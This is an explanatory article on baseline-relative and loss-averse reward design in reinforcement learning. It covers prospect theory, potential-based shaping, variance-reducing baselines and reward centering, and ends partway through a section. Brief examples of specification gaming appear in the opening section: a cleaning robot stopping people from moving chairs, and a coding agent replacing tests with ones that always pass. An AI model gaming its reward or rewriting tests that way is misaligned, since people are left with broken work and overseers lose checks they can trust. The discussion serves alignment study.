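# Baseline-relative rewards and loss aversion in reinforcement learning agents

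## Rewards, reference points and loss aversion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called its reward. In the simplest designs, the reward measures results in absolute terms, such as points in a game, parcels delivered or a mark from a human judge. Designers can instead subtract a baseline, so that the agent gets a positive reward for beating it and a negative one for falling short. They can also multiply the negative rewards by a factor greater than one. This gives the agent a form of loss aversion, a term from the psychology of human choice for weighting a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

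These rewards interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Giving losses extra weight might make an agent careful, since a shortcut that sometimes breaks things would no longer be worth the risk. But a badly chosen baseline creates unintended incentives. A cleaning robot that loses points whenever a room differs from its morning state can protect its score by stopping people from moving the chairs. This would be a case of specification gaming, which the essay *Reward Function Design* defines as when a reward function rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended. One of the essay's examples is a coding agent that earns points for passing tests and replaces them with tests that always pass.

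### The terms of reinforcement learning

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mailroom to an office upstairs. Each minute, it is in some state (its location and load) and picks an action, such as entering the lift or heading for the ramp. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to pick actions. The designers set a reward of −1 for each minute of travel and +10 for handing over the parcel.

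A reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time. Most designs discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor, γ, for each step of delay. If the agent receives −1 for each minute of a trip and then 10 on arrival, the two-minute trip by lift has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 with γ = 0.9. The ramp takes three minutes, so its return is 4.58.

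A value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state onward. By the Bellman equation, a state's value is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For a robot that always takes the lift, the value of the halfway point is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the value of the mailroom is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. One finds the best policy by choosing the action with the largest such sum in each state. Chen (2026) does this in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* for an agent that chooses repeatedly between a safe and a risky move.

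A real robot has to estimate its values from experience. It does so with the prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the estimate for the state it left, r the reward it received and V(s′) the estimate for the state it reached. One morning the lift stops at every floor, and after a minute the robot is somewhere it values at only 5. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 6.2 = −2.7. The robot then moves its estimate for the mailroom by a small fraction of that error; with a fraction of 0.1, the estimate drops from 6.2 to 5.93. The comparison with an expectation corrects the estimate and leaves the reward alone. Designers write the reward function, whereas the agent learns the value function, and as *Reward Function Design* points out, the two can come apart in situations unlike those of training.

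Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. After each trip the algorithm works out which change to the policy's internal parameters, θ, would make the chosen action a more likely, and moves them that way in proportion to how well the trip went:

θ ← θ + η (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s).

Here G is the return, η is a small step size, π(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state, and b is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return. Suppose the robot chooses between the lift and the ramp by tossing a coin, so that its average return is 5.39. Without b, every trip makes its own route more likely, because both returns are positive, and the lift becomes more likely overall only because its updates are larger. With b = 5.39, G − b is +0.81 for a lift trip and −0.81 for a ramp trip. These differences are the advantages of the two actions. Because subtracting b reduces noise in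 the updates without changing their expected value, b is a variance-reducing baseline.

### The reference point in human choice

*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) introduced loss aversion to economics as part of an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. In expected utility theory, as Kahneman and Tversky describe it, a person adds a possible gain or loss to what they already own and judges the total. In prospect theory, people judge the change itself, measured from a reference point that is usually the status quo. Loss aversion means that the curve relating these changes to subjective value is steeper for losses than for gains. The curve also flattens as gains or losses grow, so going from losing $100 to losing $200 matters less than losing the first $100.

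Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the curve a formula. With y as the change from the reference point,

v(y) = y^α when y ≥ 0, and v(y) = −λ(−y)^β when y < 0.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the curve flattens, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With these values, a gain of $100 has a value of about 57.5 and a loss of $100 about −129.5. A person with this curve would refuse a fair coin toss to win or lose $100, and would need a possible win of about $251 to accept the same possible loss. This calculation leaves out the theory's separate adjustment to probabilities.

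If α and β differ, a loss of size y weighs λy^(β−α) times as much as an equal gain, and this ratio changes when one counts in cents instead of dollars. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, note that the ratio no longer depends on the units when the exponents are equal. They also list a definition of loss aversion as the slope just below the reference point divided by the slope just above it. Rewards have arbitrary units too, so a designer who wants λ to have a single meaning does best with a value function that is linear on each side of zero, which makes the definitions agree.

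### How loss-averse people are

The well-known loss aversion estimate of 2.25 came, according to Brown and colleagues, from only 25 graduate students who answered lottery questions with no money at stake. It later became a default setting in financial simulations. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a somewhat lower mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. The median in the working-paper version was 1.69, because a tail of high estimates pulls the mean up.

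Stricter selections of the evidence produce much smaller estimates of λ. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted one model to the raw data from 17 articles on gambles that mix gains with losses and got an average of 1.31. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found a λ of only 1.07, not significantly above 1, for lotteries with gains and losses of equal size that came in no particular order. Yechiam, who co-wrote both papers, has long been sceptical of loss aversion, but there is a good reason to restrict the analysis to equal-sized amounts.

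*How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the ranges of possible gains and losses. When losses covered a narrower range than gains, people weighed losses more heavily. When the ranges were swapped, λ fell below 1, meaning that people weighed gains more heavily, and with equal ranges there was only very weak loss aversion. Walasek and Stewart propose that people judge an amount by its rank among comparable amounts in memory. A $10 loss ranks fairly high among losses of up to $20, while a $10 gain ranks lower among gains of up to $40. A study that offers wide gains and narrow losses will therefore find loss aversion partly because of the amounts it offers.

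There is still evidence of loss aversion. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45 at low stakes and at stakes 200 times as high, though all the choices were hypothetical. A mean coefficient near 2 fairly describes the published estimates, but it is probably too high as an estimate of a stable human trait. Human behavior is therefore a weak justification for setting an agent's λ to 2.25.

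Like the coefficient, the reference point is not fixed. Mellers et al. (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, asked people to imagine a salary and rate, from −5 to 5, how they would feel about it and about $10,000 more or less. At a starting salary of $60,000, the cut lowered the average rating by 3.88 points and the raise increased it by 1.56. At $20,000, the pattern reversed, and the cut lowered the rating by 1.49 while the raise increased it by 4.55. Expected exam grades and exercise goals worked as reference points in much the same way. The wording of the question also mattered. When asked which change would feel more intense, most people chose the loss at either starting salary.

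A loss-aversion coefficient (λ) that researchers infer from choices also differs from one that a designer writes into a reward. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered the language model ChatGPT-4o a series of coin tosses with a $6 win and a loss that grew dollar by dollar. A model that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 one has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, and they took the midpoint, 1.35. With no other material in the prompt, the average λ was 1.09. When the prompt included the abstract of the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues and an instruction to answer only from it, the average rose to 1.79, although the model's reward and training had not changed.

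### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. It is often confused with loss aversion, but it doesn't require a reference point. An agent is risk-averse if each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. Suppose an agent values a total of w dollars at √w. A sure $50 is then worth 7.07 to it, and an even chance of $0 or $100 is worth 5, so it takes the sure $50.

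Another agent values money along a straight line with a kink at the reference point, so that gains count once and losses count twice. Its choice between the same two options depends on where the reference point lies. At $0, neither option contains a loss, both are worth 50, and the agent is indifferent. At $50, the sure amount is worth 0 and the gamble is worth either +50 or −100, an average of −25, so the agent chooses the sure $50. At $100, neither option contains a gain, both are worth −100, and the agent is indifferent again.

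The two also differ for small stakes. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range, so the square-root agent with $10,000 would pay about $0.000025 to avoid a toss for one dollar. The kinked agent, with its reference point at its present wealth, would pay 25 cents. The kink remains however small the stakes are, so loss aversion can make an agent cautious even about very small bets.

Loss aversion does not always produce caution. The prospect-theory curve flattens as losses grow, which favours gambling once an agent is below its reference point. At Tversky and Kahneman's settings, a sure loss of $50 has a value of −70.4, while an even chance of losing $100 or nothing has a value of −64.7, so the agent prefers the gamble. Mellers et al. give the human example of a racegoer who is $100 down and bets to get it back. A designer who copies the whole human curve also reproduces this tendency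 to gamble. A value function made of two straight lines that meet in a kink at the reference point avoids it.

### The general form

Without the psychology, a loss-averse reward is

r′ = v(x − b),

where x is some measured result, b is the baseline and v is a function that is steeper below zero than above it. In the plainest version v leaves gains alone and multiplies losses by λ. Let x be the parcels that the robot delivers in an hour, with b = 6 and λ = 2. An hour with eight deliveries earns 2, and an hour with four costs 4. A crowded shortcut that yields eight or four with equal chance then averages −1, and a slow, dependable route that yields six every hour gets 0. With λ = 1 the two would tie.

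This formula requires the designer to make three decisions. One is what x measures, because the agent has no reason to protect anything that x leaves out. If x counts only parcels, a gouged wall is not a loss. x could instead count the unbroken objects in the building, or be the score that a judge gives to a chatbot's answer.

The baseline b could be a fixed target, the state of the building when the shift began, or the state it would be in had the robot stayed in its dock (an inaction baseline). It could also be the robot's own recent average, in which case a poor week lowers the baseline for the next one. The last choice is whether to apply v to each step's reward, the return of the whole trip or the learning signal. These options produce different agents, because doubling each loss before summing is not the same as doubling the sum when it is negative.

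The baseline b plays different roles in the policy-gradient update and in r′. The policy-gradient update subtracts b and applies no nonlinear function afterwards, so the lift's return exceeds the ramp's by 1.62 whether b is 4, 5.39 or 7. If v with λ = 2 is applied to each return minus b, the gap becomes 1.62 at b = 4, 2.43 at b = 5.39 and 3.24 at b = 7. The baseline is then a reference point, because it determines which results count as losses. When both routes have certain returns, the lift still ranks first, because v preserves their order. When the returns are uncertain, changing b can change which route is best.

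## When subtracting a baseline changes nothing

When gains and losses count equally, subtracting a baseline often doesn't change the best policy. This holds for a constant subtracted from every reward in a task that never ends, for certain scores assigned to states, and for the baseline b in a policy-gradient update. Each result depends on a condition that a designer can break by accident.

### Constant shifts and early termination

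Suppose a designer subtracts the same number, c, from every reward in a task that never ends. The return then falls by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ),

whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.6, every policy loses 6, so the best policy stays the best.

The proof requires every policy to collect the same number of rewards, which fails when the agent can end the episode. Suppose the agent can leave now for a reward of 5 or take ten steps that earn 1 each, with no discounting. Staying is better, since it earns 10 in total. If the designer subtracts 0.6 from every reward, leaving is worth 4.4 and staying is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent now leaves immediately. The two options are equal at a baseline of c = 5/9, and any larger baseline makes leaving better because it is subtracted once if the agent leaves and ten times if it stays.

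Adding a constant has the opposite effect, because it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delay their end.

Designers often want to penalize time. Without the parcel robot's −1 per minute (and without discounting), the lift and the ramp would tie. Removing such a penalty can therefore leave the agent with nothing to optimize. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid where the agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Subtracting the average reward, which is −1, turns every reward into zero and makes all policies equally good.

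One way to restore the invariance is to keep subtracting the baseline after the agent quits. Over the same ten steps, the agent that quits then has 5 − 6 = −1 and the one that stays has 4, so the gap is 5 again. Another way is to treat the end of an episode as one event in a longer stream of rewards. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) did this with simulated walking robots in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. When a robot was about to fall, they returned it to its starting position with a penalty of 10 and kept counting its rewards after the reset.

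Counting those later rewards changed how the robots walked. A humanoid robot trained this way with soft actor-critic needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps and earned 8.01 per step. A second robot, trained on rewards only up to the reset, needed 1.4 resets and earned 6.16. A robot loses far more from a fall that ends all future reward than from one that subtracts 10 points, so the second robot learned to walk cautiously without any loss aversion in its reward.

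### Potential-based shaping

An agent that gets a reward only at its goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so designers often add rewards for progress. These rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each move gives a reward of −1, and each move towards the goal adds 3. A move towards the goal and a move back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain reward forever by going back and forth.

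Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the cycling example, a move away from the goal now loses the 3 points that a move towards it gained. The loop costs 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

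The general proof adds up the extra rewards over T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this is true however the environment responds to the agent's actions.

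Conversely, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any change to the reward that shifts all returns from the same starting state by the same amount must be potential-based shaping. Subtracting c from every reward is the special case in which every state has the potential c/(1 − γ).

Klassen notes that a state's value under the best policy makes a good potential, since the best achievable return from every state is then zero, which makes learning easy. For the parcel robot, the mailroom has a value of 6.2 and the halfway point of the lift trip has a value of 8. The shaped reward for the first minute in the lift is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 6.2 = 0. After a minute on the ramp, the robot still has two minutes to go, so its state has a value of 6.2 and the shaped reward is −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 − 6.2 = −1.62. Every later step on either route has a shaped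 reward of 0. The lift's return is still 1.62 higher than the ramp's, as it was with the original rewards.

These shaped rewards are the prediction errors of an agent whose value estimates are already correct. A designer can therefore reward an agent for doing better than expected without changing its best policy, as long as the expectation is a fixed score for each state. An expectation that follows the agent's own recent rewards can change the best policy.

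The end of an episode can again change which behavior is best. Training programs often cut episodes off after a set number of steps, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the final potential then stays in the return. Suppose the mailroom has a potential of 0 and the spot outside the office door has a potential of 8, with no discounting. A robot standing at the door when time runs out keeps the 8 points without delivering anything. If it could have earned 3 points by sorting letters downstairs, the shaping makes waiting at the door the better choice.

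Grześ proposed setting the potential of every final state to zero, so that the agent loses the 8 points again on the last step. With discounting, this rule also makes a constant shift safe, because an agent that quits loses c/(1 − γ) at once, as much as it would have lost by staying forever. But in a task that gives a reward only at the goal, all episodes that miss the goal then have the same return, even those that came close. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* therefore leaves the final potentials in place, which speeds up learning but may change the best policy.

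According to Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee still holds when potentials change during training if each step subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the new potential of the state it reaches. Preserving the best policy has proved harder when potentials also depend on actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the best policy, and proposed fading out the extra reward before training ends.

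Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment, which is a risk for a designer who only wants to speed up learning. But potential-based shaping is the wrong tool for preventing side effects, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose Φ is minus the number of broken vases, and γ = 0.9. A robot that breaks a vase gets −0.9 at that step. At every later step it gets 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = +0.1, and these later rewards have a discounted sum of exactly 0.9, which cancels the penalty. A loss weight applied to each step would prevent this exact cancellation.

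### Variance-reducing baselines

The baseline b in the policy-gradient update does not touch the reward. It enters the learning signal, (G − b)∇ log π(a|s), and its average contribution in a given state is

−b Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = −b Σ ∇π(a|s) = −b∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all actions. The first step uses the fact that ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, and the second that probabilities always add up to 1. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this proof for a constant b and credit the result to Williams. Since the argument works within one state at a time, b can differ between states, as the textbook treatment in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows.

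However, the baseline must not depend on the chosen action. If b were each action's own expected return, the average update would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

How much noise a baseline removes depends on its value. Suppose the parcel robot already takes the lift on 90 percent of its trips, and θ is a single number that sets the log-odds of taking it. Then ∇ log π is 0.1 after a lift trip and −0.9 after a ramp trip. Multiplying by G − b gives the following updates, before the step size:

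| Baseline b | After a lift trip | After a ramp trip | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −4.12 | 0.146 | 1.42 |
| 6.04 (average return) | 0.016 | 1.31 | 0.146 | 0.39 |
| 4.74 (variance-minimising) | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0 |

The average update is the same in all three rows. Without a baseline, each rare ramp trip moves the policy sharply towards the ramp, which is the wrong direction, and it takes several lift trips to reverse that change. With the best baseline, either trip gives the correct update, though in larger problems some noise remains even with the best baseline.

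To find the best constant, one only has to minimise the average squared update, because the average update does not depend on b. This is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[‖∇ log π‖² G] / E[‖∇ log π‖²].

So b* is a weighted average of the returns, in which trips with a larger gradient count for more. In the example, it lies close to the ramp's return of 4.58 because the ramp is the rare choice and has the larger gradient. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) derived this baseline for tasks with many states and showed that the popular choice, a plain average, can be suboptimal. They also proved that the extra variance of any other baseline grows with the square of its distance from the best one, so a baseline that is off by 2 adds four times as much variance as one that is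 off by 1.

Weaver and Tao found more support for using the average reward as a baseline. They proved that when rewards arrive over a long period and the discount factor approaches 1, the best constant to subtract from each reward approaches the long-term average reward. In a three-state test problem, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average at 0.99. The two results are compatible because Weaver and Tao's holds only in the limit. In experiments by Greensmith and colleagues on a three-state problem with a discount factor of 0.95, an average-value baseline performed better than no baseline, and the optimal baseline performed best.

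Most current algorithms use an estimate of the state's value as b, because it is easier to learn than the weighted average. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this baseline gives almost the lowest possible variance. *KL for a KL* (2026) also uses it to train one language model to imitate another. Other methods for language models use the average score of a group of answers.

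### Reward centering

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it may still make learning harder. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, where the agent earns 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other moves, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Almost all of each value is the same constant, 100, which is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. The algorithm has to learn this constant separately for every state even though it doesn't affect which action is best, and small errors in it can hide the differences between states that do.

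Reward centering removes the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, r̄, from each reward, so that the prediction error becomes

δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s).

With a correct r̄, the values in the loop are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The simplest estimate of r̄ is a running average of past rewards. This estimate is wrong when the agent learns about one policy while following another, because it averages the rewards from the policy the agent follows. In one test by Naik and colleagues, it settled near 0.5 when the correct figure was 0.25. Their second version, which adjusts r̄ by a small fraction of each prediction error, came much closer.

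Naik and colleagues tested the second version with Q-learning, a method that estimates a value for every action in every state. In one task, jobs with priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8 arrived in a queue, and the agent earned a reward proportional to the priority of each job it accepted. At a discount factor of 0.999, typical learned values were about 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Only ordinary Q-learning did worse as the discount factor approached 1. Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all rewards. The best policy was the same in each case, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently, while centered Q-learning hardly changed.

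Larger tests confirm most of this. Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained four widely used algorithms on each. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations. On one four-legged robot, two of the algorithms did worse than a policy that moved at random. Centering the rewards removed the effect of the shift.

Centering also helped when nobody had shifted the rewards. The four algorithms' average gains, measured relative to a random policy, ranged from 9 to 158 percent. The 158 percent gain, for soft actor-critic, falls to about 7 percent without one swimming task. DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, gained an average of 11 percent on six Atari games.

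Wan and colleagues found that, unlike in the smaller tasks, performance with centering still declined as the discount factor approached 1, though much less sharply than without it. The simple running average also helped, despite its theoretical flaw. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) used it in a never-ending task and found that training was less sensitive to the discount factor than ordinary episodic training. The two set-ups also handle resets differently, so centering may not explain all of the improvement.

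### Whether reward has a meaningful zero

If adding a constant to every reward never changes the best policy in an endless task, then there is no real difference between a punishment and a smaller reward in such a task. An agent that gets 1 for one action and 3 for another should learn the same policy as an agent that gets −1 and 1 for those actions. On this view, the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale.

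That is correct for the best policy, but an agent that is still learning can be sensitive to the zero point. The noise in a policy-gradient update grows with the square of the baseline's error, so rewards far from zero slow learning unless something else centers them. Even if the agent would eventually find the best policy, that helps little in a large world, where it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible actions and has to generalise from them. The experiments with an added 100 support this concern, since those agents mostly failed to recover in 3 million steps.

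The zero point also affects what an agent tries, even when it doesn't change which action is best. Suppose the parcel robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both routes, always takes the route with the higher estimate, and replaces that estimate with the return of its latest trip. If it happens to take the ramp first, the ramp's estimate rises to 4.58, the lift's stays at 0, and the robot never tries the lift. If the designer subtracts 10 from the return of every trip, the ramp's estimate drops to −5.42 instead. The lift's estimate of 0 is now higher, so the robot tries the lift, gets −3.8, and keeps using it because −3.8 is still higher than −5.42.

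Learning depends on the gap between the rewards and the agent's initial estimates. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to those initial estimates. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this dependence. Adding a suitable constant to the potential leaves the differences in potential between states unchanged but can make the shaping more effective, and tests on grid worlds and two simple control tasks confirmed this.

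Some arguments for a meaningful zero come from biology. Many simple organisms keep moving in the same direction while conditions improve and turn at random when they get worse. Good and bad signals therefore trigger different behaviour, and the boundary between them is roughly what the organism could expect from a new random direction. The need to save energy might also determine where zero lies. If a signal uses energy in proportion to its size, setting zero at the median outcome uses the least energy, because ordinary results then need almost no signal. Both ideas are speculative as accounts of pleasure and pain. They also define zero relative to what usually happens, so it would have to shift if all outcomes improved by the same amount.

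In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, zero is likewise the value of news one already knew to be true. If an event would be good news, its failure to happen must be bad news, though only slightly bad if the event was unlikely. This is why a losing lottery ticket is a small disappointment. Zero therefore has a definite meaning, but choosing a different zero would not change the ranking of options.

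When a nonlinear function is applied to the reward, the choice of zero affects even an agent that has finished learning. Wan and colleagues note that programs that learn Atari games usually replace each reward with its sign to keep training stable. Rewards of 1 and 3 then both become 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the larger. If the designer first subtracts 2, they become −1 and 1, and the agent strongly prefers the larger. The kink in a loss-averse reward has a similar but milder effect, because it sets the point above which an extra unit counts for less.

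## Where the extra weight on losses is applied

Suppose one policy earns 10 on its first step and loses 8 on its second, while a safe policy earns 1 and stops. A designer who wants losses to count double (λ = 2) can double each negative reward. The first policy then scores 10 − 16 = −6, so the safe one is better. The designer can instead add up the rewards and double the total only if it is negative. The first policy's total is +2, so nothing is doubled and the first policy is better. A third method leaves the rewards unchanged and doubles the agent's negative prediction errors during learning. The first policy is also better under this method, but the method treats uncertain rewards differently from the other two. The examples below use λ = 2, a reference point of zero and no discounting, unless otherwise stated.

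### Each step's reward

The simplest method replaces each reward r with

r′ = r + (λ − 1)·min(0, r),

where min(0, r) equals r for a loss and 0 for a gain. The result is an ordinary reward, so the Bellman equation still holds and any standard algorithm can learn from it. He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, proves that Q-learning converges under its usual conditions when it uses this reward. It converges to the best policy for r′, which may differ from the best policy for r.

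The agent now maximises its expected return minus (λ − 1) times its expected losses along the way. The penalty applies to each loss even if the agent earns the amount back a moment later. This suits harms that later success does not repair, such as a vase broken on the way to a delivery, but it works badly for a shopkeeper, who always has to buy stock before selling it.

Weighting losses at each step may not make an agent any more careful. The parcel robot gets −1 for each minute and +10 for a delivery. Suppose it also gets −5 for a collision. Doubling the losses changes the penalties to −2 for a minute and −10 for a collision, so a collision is still as bad as five minutes of delay, and the robot takes the same risks to save time as before. But a delivery is now worth less relative to the penalties, so the robot gives up sooner. If a difficult delivery has expected penalties of 7, the extra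 weight lowers its value from 10 − 7 = 3 to 10 − 14 = −4, and the robot stays in its dock.

### The cost of round trips

A loss weight on each step breaks the cancellation that makes potential-based shaping harmless. If a score rises by 3 and then falls by 3, the agent receives

3 − 3λ = −3(λ − 1).

With λ = 2, each round trip costs 3 points. For a longer path, let U be the sum of all the rises and D the sum of all the falls. U − D is the difference between the final score and the first one, so the weighted total is

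U − λD = (final score − first score) − (λ − 1)D.

The first term is the same for every path between the same two points. The second depends on how far the score fell along the way, so it can change which path is best. Suppose the parcel robot gains a point for each metre it moves towards the office and loses a point for each metre it moves away. The lift is 3 metres behind it, and the ramp leads steadily towards the office. Before these points are added, the lift trip is worth 8 and the ramp trip 7. With λ = 1, the points add the same amount to both trips. With λ = 2, the lift trip loses an extra 3, which reduces its worth from 8 to 5, and the robot takes the slower ramp.

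Sometimes the designer wants this effect. In the earlier vase example, later rewards exactly offset the shaping penalty of 0.9. Doubling the loss raises the penalty to 1.8 but leaves the later rewards unchanged, so breaking the vase now leaves a net penalty of 0.9.

When λ is below 1, the agent gains reward by going in circles. With λ = 0.5, a rise and fall of 3 points yields +1.5, and the agent can repeat it forever, like the simulated cyclist that collected bonuses by riding around its starting point. A designer can create this problem without explicitly setting λ. Multiplying gains by 1.5, which He tried in one experiment, gives losses two thirds of the weight of gains.

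The penalty for round trips also depends on how often the agent measures its score. Suppose a share price goes up by 1, down by 1, up, down and up again over five days. An agent that checks once a week sees a gain of 1. One that checks daily sees three gains and two losses, and with λ = 2 it scores 3 − 4 = −1. For a price that moves at random with no trend, checking four times as often doubles the expected penalty. Two agents with the same λ can therefore differ greatly in caution if they use different time steps.

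### Experiments with weighted steps

The trading study by He tested this kind of reward on simulated share prices. Each price series started at 100 and changed every day for 200 days by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A Q-learning agent saw which of several price bands the share was in and chose to buy, sell or hold. Its reward was the daily change in the value of its portfolio, with losses multiplied by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3.

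The loss-averse agents mostly failed to beat the unbiased one. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 brought no consistent improvement, and agents with multipliers of 2.5 and 3 lost money faster. Results varied widely between rounds of training. The study suggests that a better model might need a reference point, but this reward already uses the previous day's portfolio value as one.

Loss aversion could not have raised expected profit in this experiment, because the price had no trend and every trading strategy therefore had an expected profit of zero. Holding one share for a day has an expected weighted reward of about −0.40(λ − 1), and holding cash has a reward of zero, so the best policy for any λ above 1 is to own nothing. The agents' losses therefore show that they learned poorly. Agents that began with 5 or 10 shares did much better than agents that began with none. A price with no trend cannot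 produce that advantage on average, so it probably came from the particular price series or the way the program counted returns. The experiment is good evidence that a loss multiplier does not create profit where there is none, but it is weak evidence about markets where avoiding losses is possible.

*Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2019) reports a more favourable result. It uses a game called Battle of the Exes, in which two players repeatedly move towards two spots, one with a high reward and one with a low one. If both go to the same spot, neither gets anything. One player can take the high reward every time, or the two can take turns. In one version the players commit to a spot at the start of each round, and in the other they can change direction on the way.

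Both players were Q-learning agents, and each got the reward

r − α·max(0, other's recent earnings − own recent earnings),

where recent earnings are the sum of the last two rewards. If the spots paid 4 and 1, an agent that had twice settled for the low reward would be 6 behind. With α = 0.5, settling for it again would give 1 − 3 = −2. Agents that take turns each earn 5 over any two rounds, so neither pays a penalty.

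Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla trained 100 pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds and measured fairness by dividing the smaller number of high rewards by the larger. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, fairness rose to 1 in both versions of the game. Without the penalty, agents that committed in advance always learned to take turns only when the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was low and training lasted more than 100,000 rounds. People learn to take turns in about 25 rounds. Agents that could change direction often kept switching and never reached a reward when there was no penalty. With the penalty, this did not happen, but some pairs still blocked each other throughout training.

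The experiment uses "loss aversion" in an unusual sense. An agent suffers a loss when it earns less than its partner, even if its own reward is positive, but earning more does not count as a gain. The penalty probably helped because it made one-sided outcomes unattractive to the agent that earned less. A multiplier on negative rewards would have had no effect because the game has no negative rewards.

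### The whole return

To weight the whole return, the algorithm adds up the rewards when an episode ends and applies the loss-averse function v to the sum, G. In the policy-gradient update, v(G) replaces G. The agent can then accept losses on the way to a good result.

When the extra weight is applied to an episode's total, the length of the episode affects how much risk the agent takes. For example, suppose losses count double and a fair coin toss wins 10 or loses 8. A single toss has a value of (10 − 16)/2 = −3, so the agent refuses it. Seven tosses have an average total of 7, and doubling the totals below zero subtracts about 6.34, so the agent accepts the series at a value of about 0.66. If the designer weighted each toss instead, the series would be worth 7 × (−3) = −21, and the agent would refuse it.

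Ordinary Bellman recursion fails for this objective because it gives each state a single value, regardless of what the agent earned before reaching it. Suppose the agent reaches a state where it can take one such toss or stop. If it has earned nothing so far, it should stop. If it has already earned 10, it should play, because the toss leads to 20 or 2, an average of 11. If it has lost 10, it should also play, because stopping is worth −20 and the toss is worth 0 or −36, an average of −18. The best action therefore depends on past earnings, which are not part of the state.

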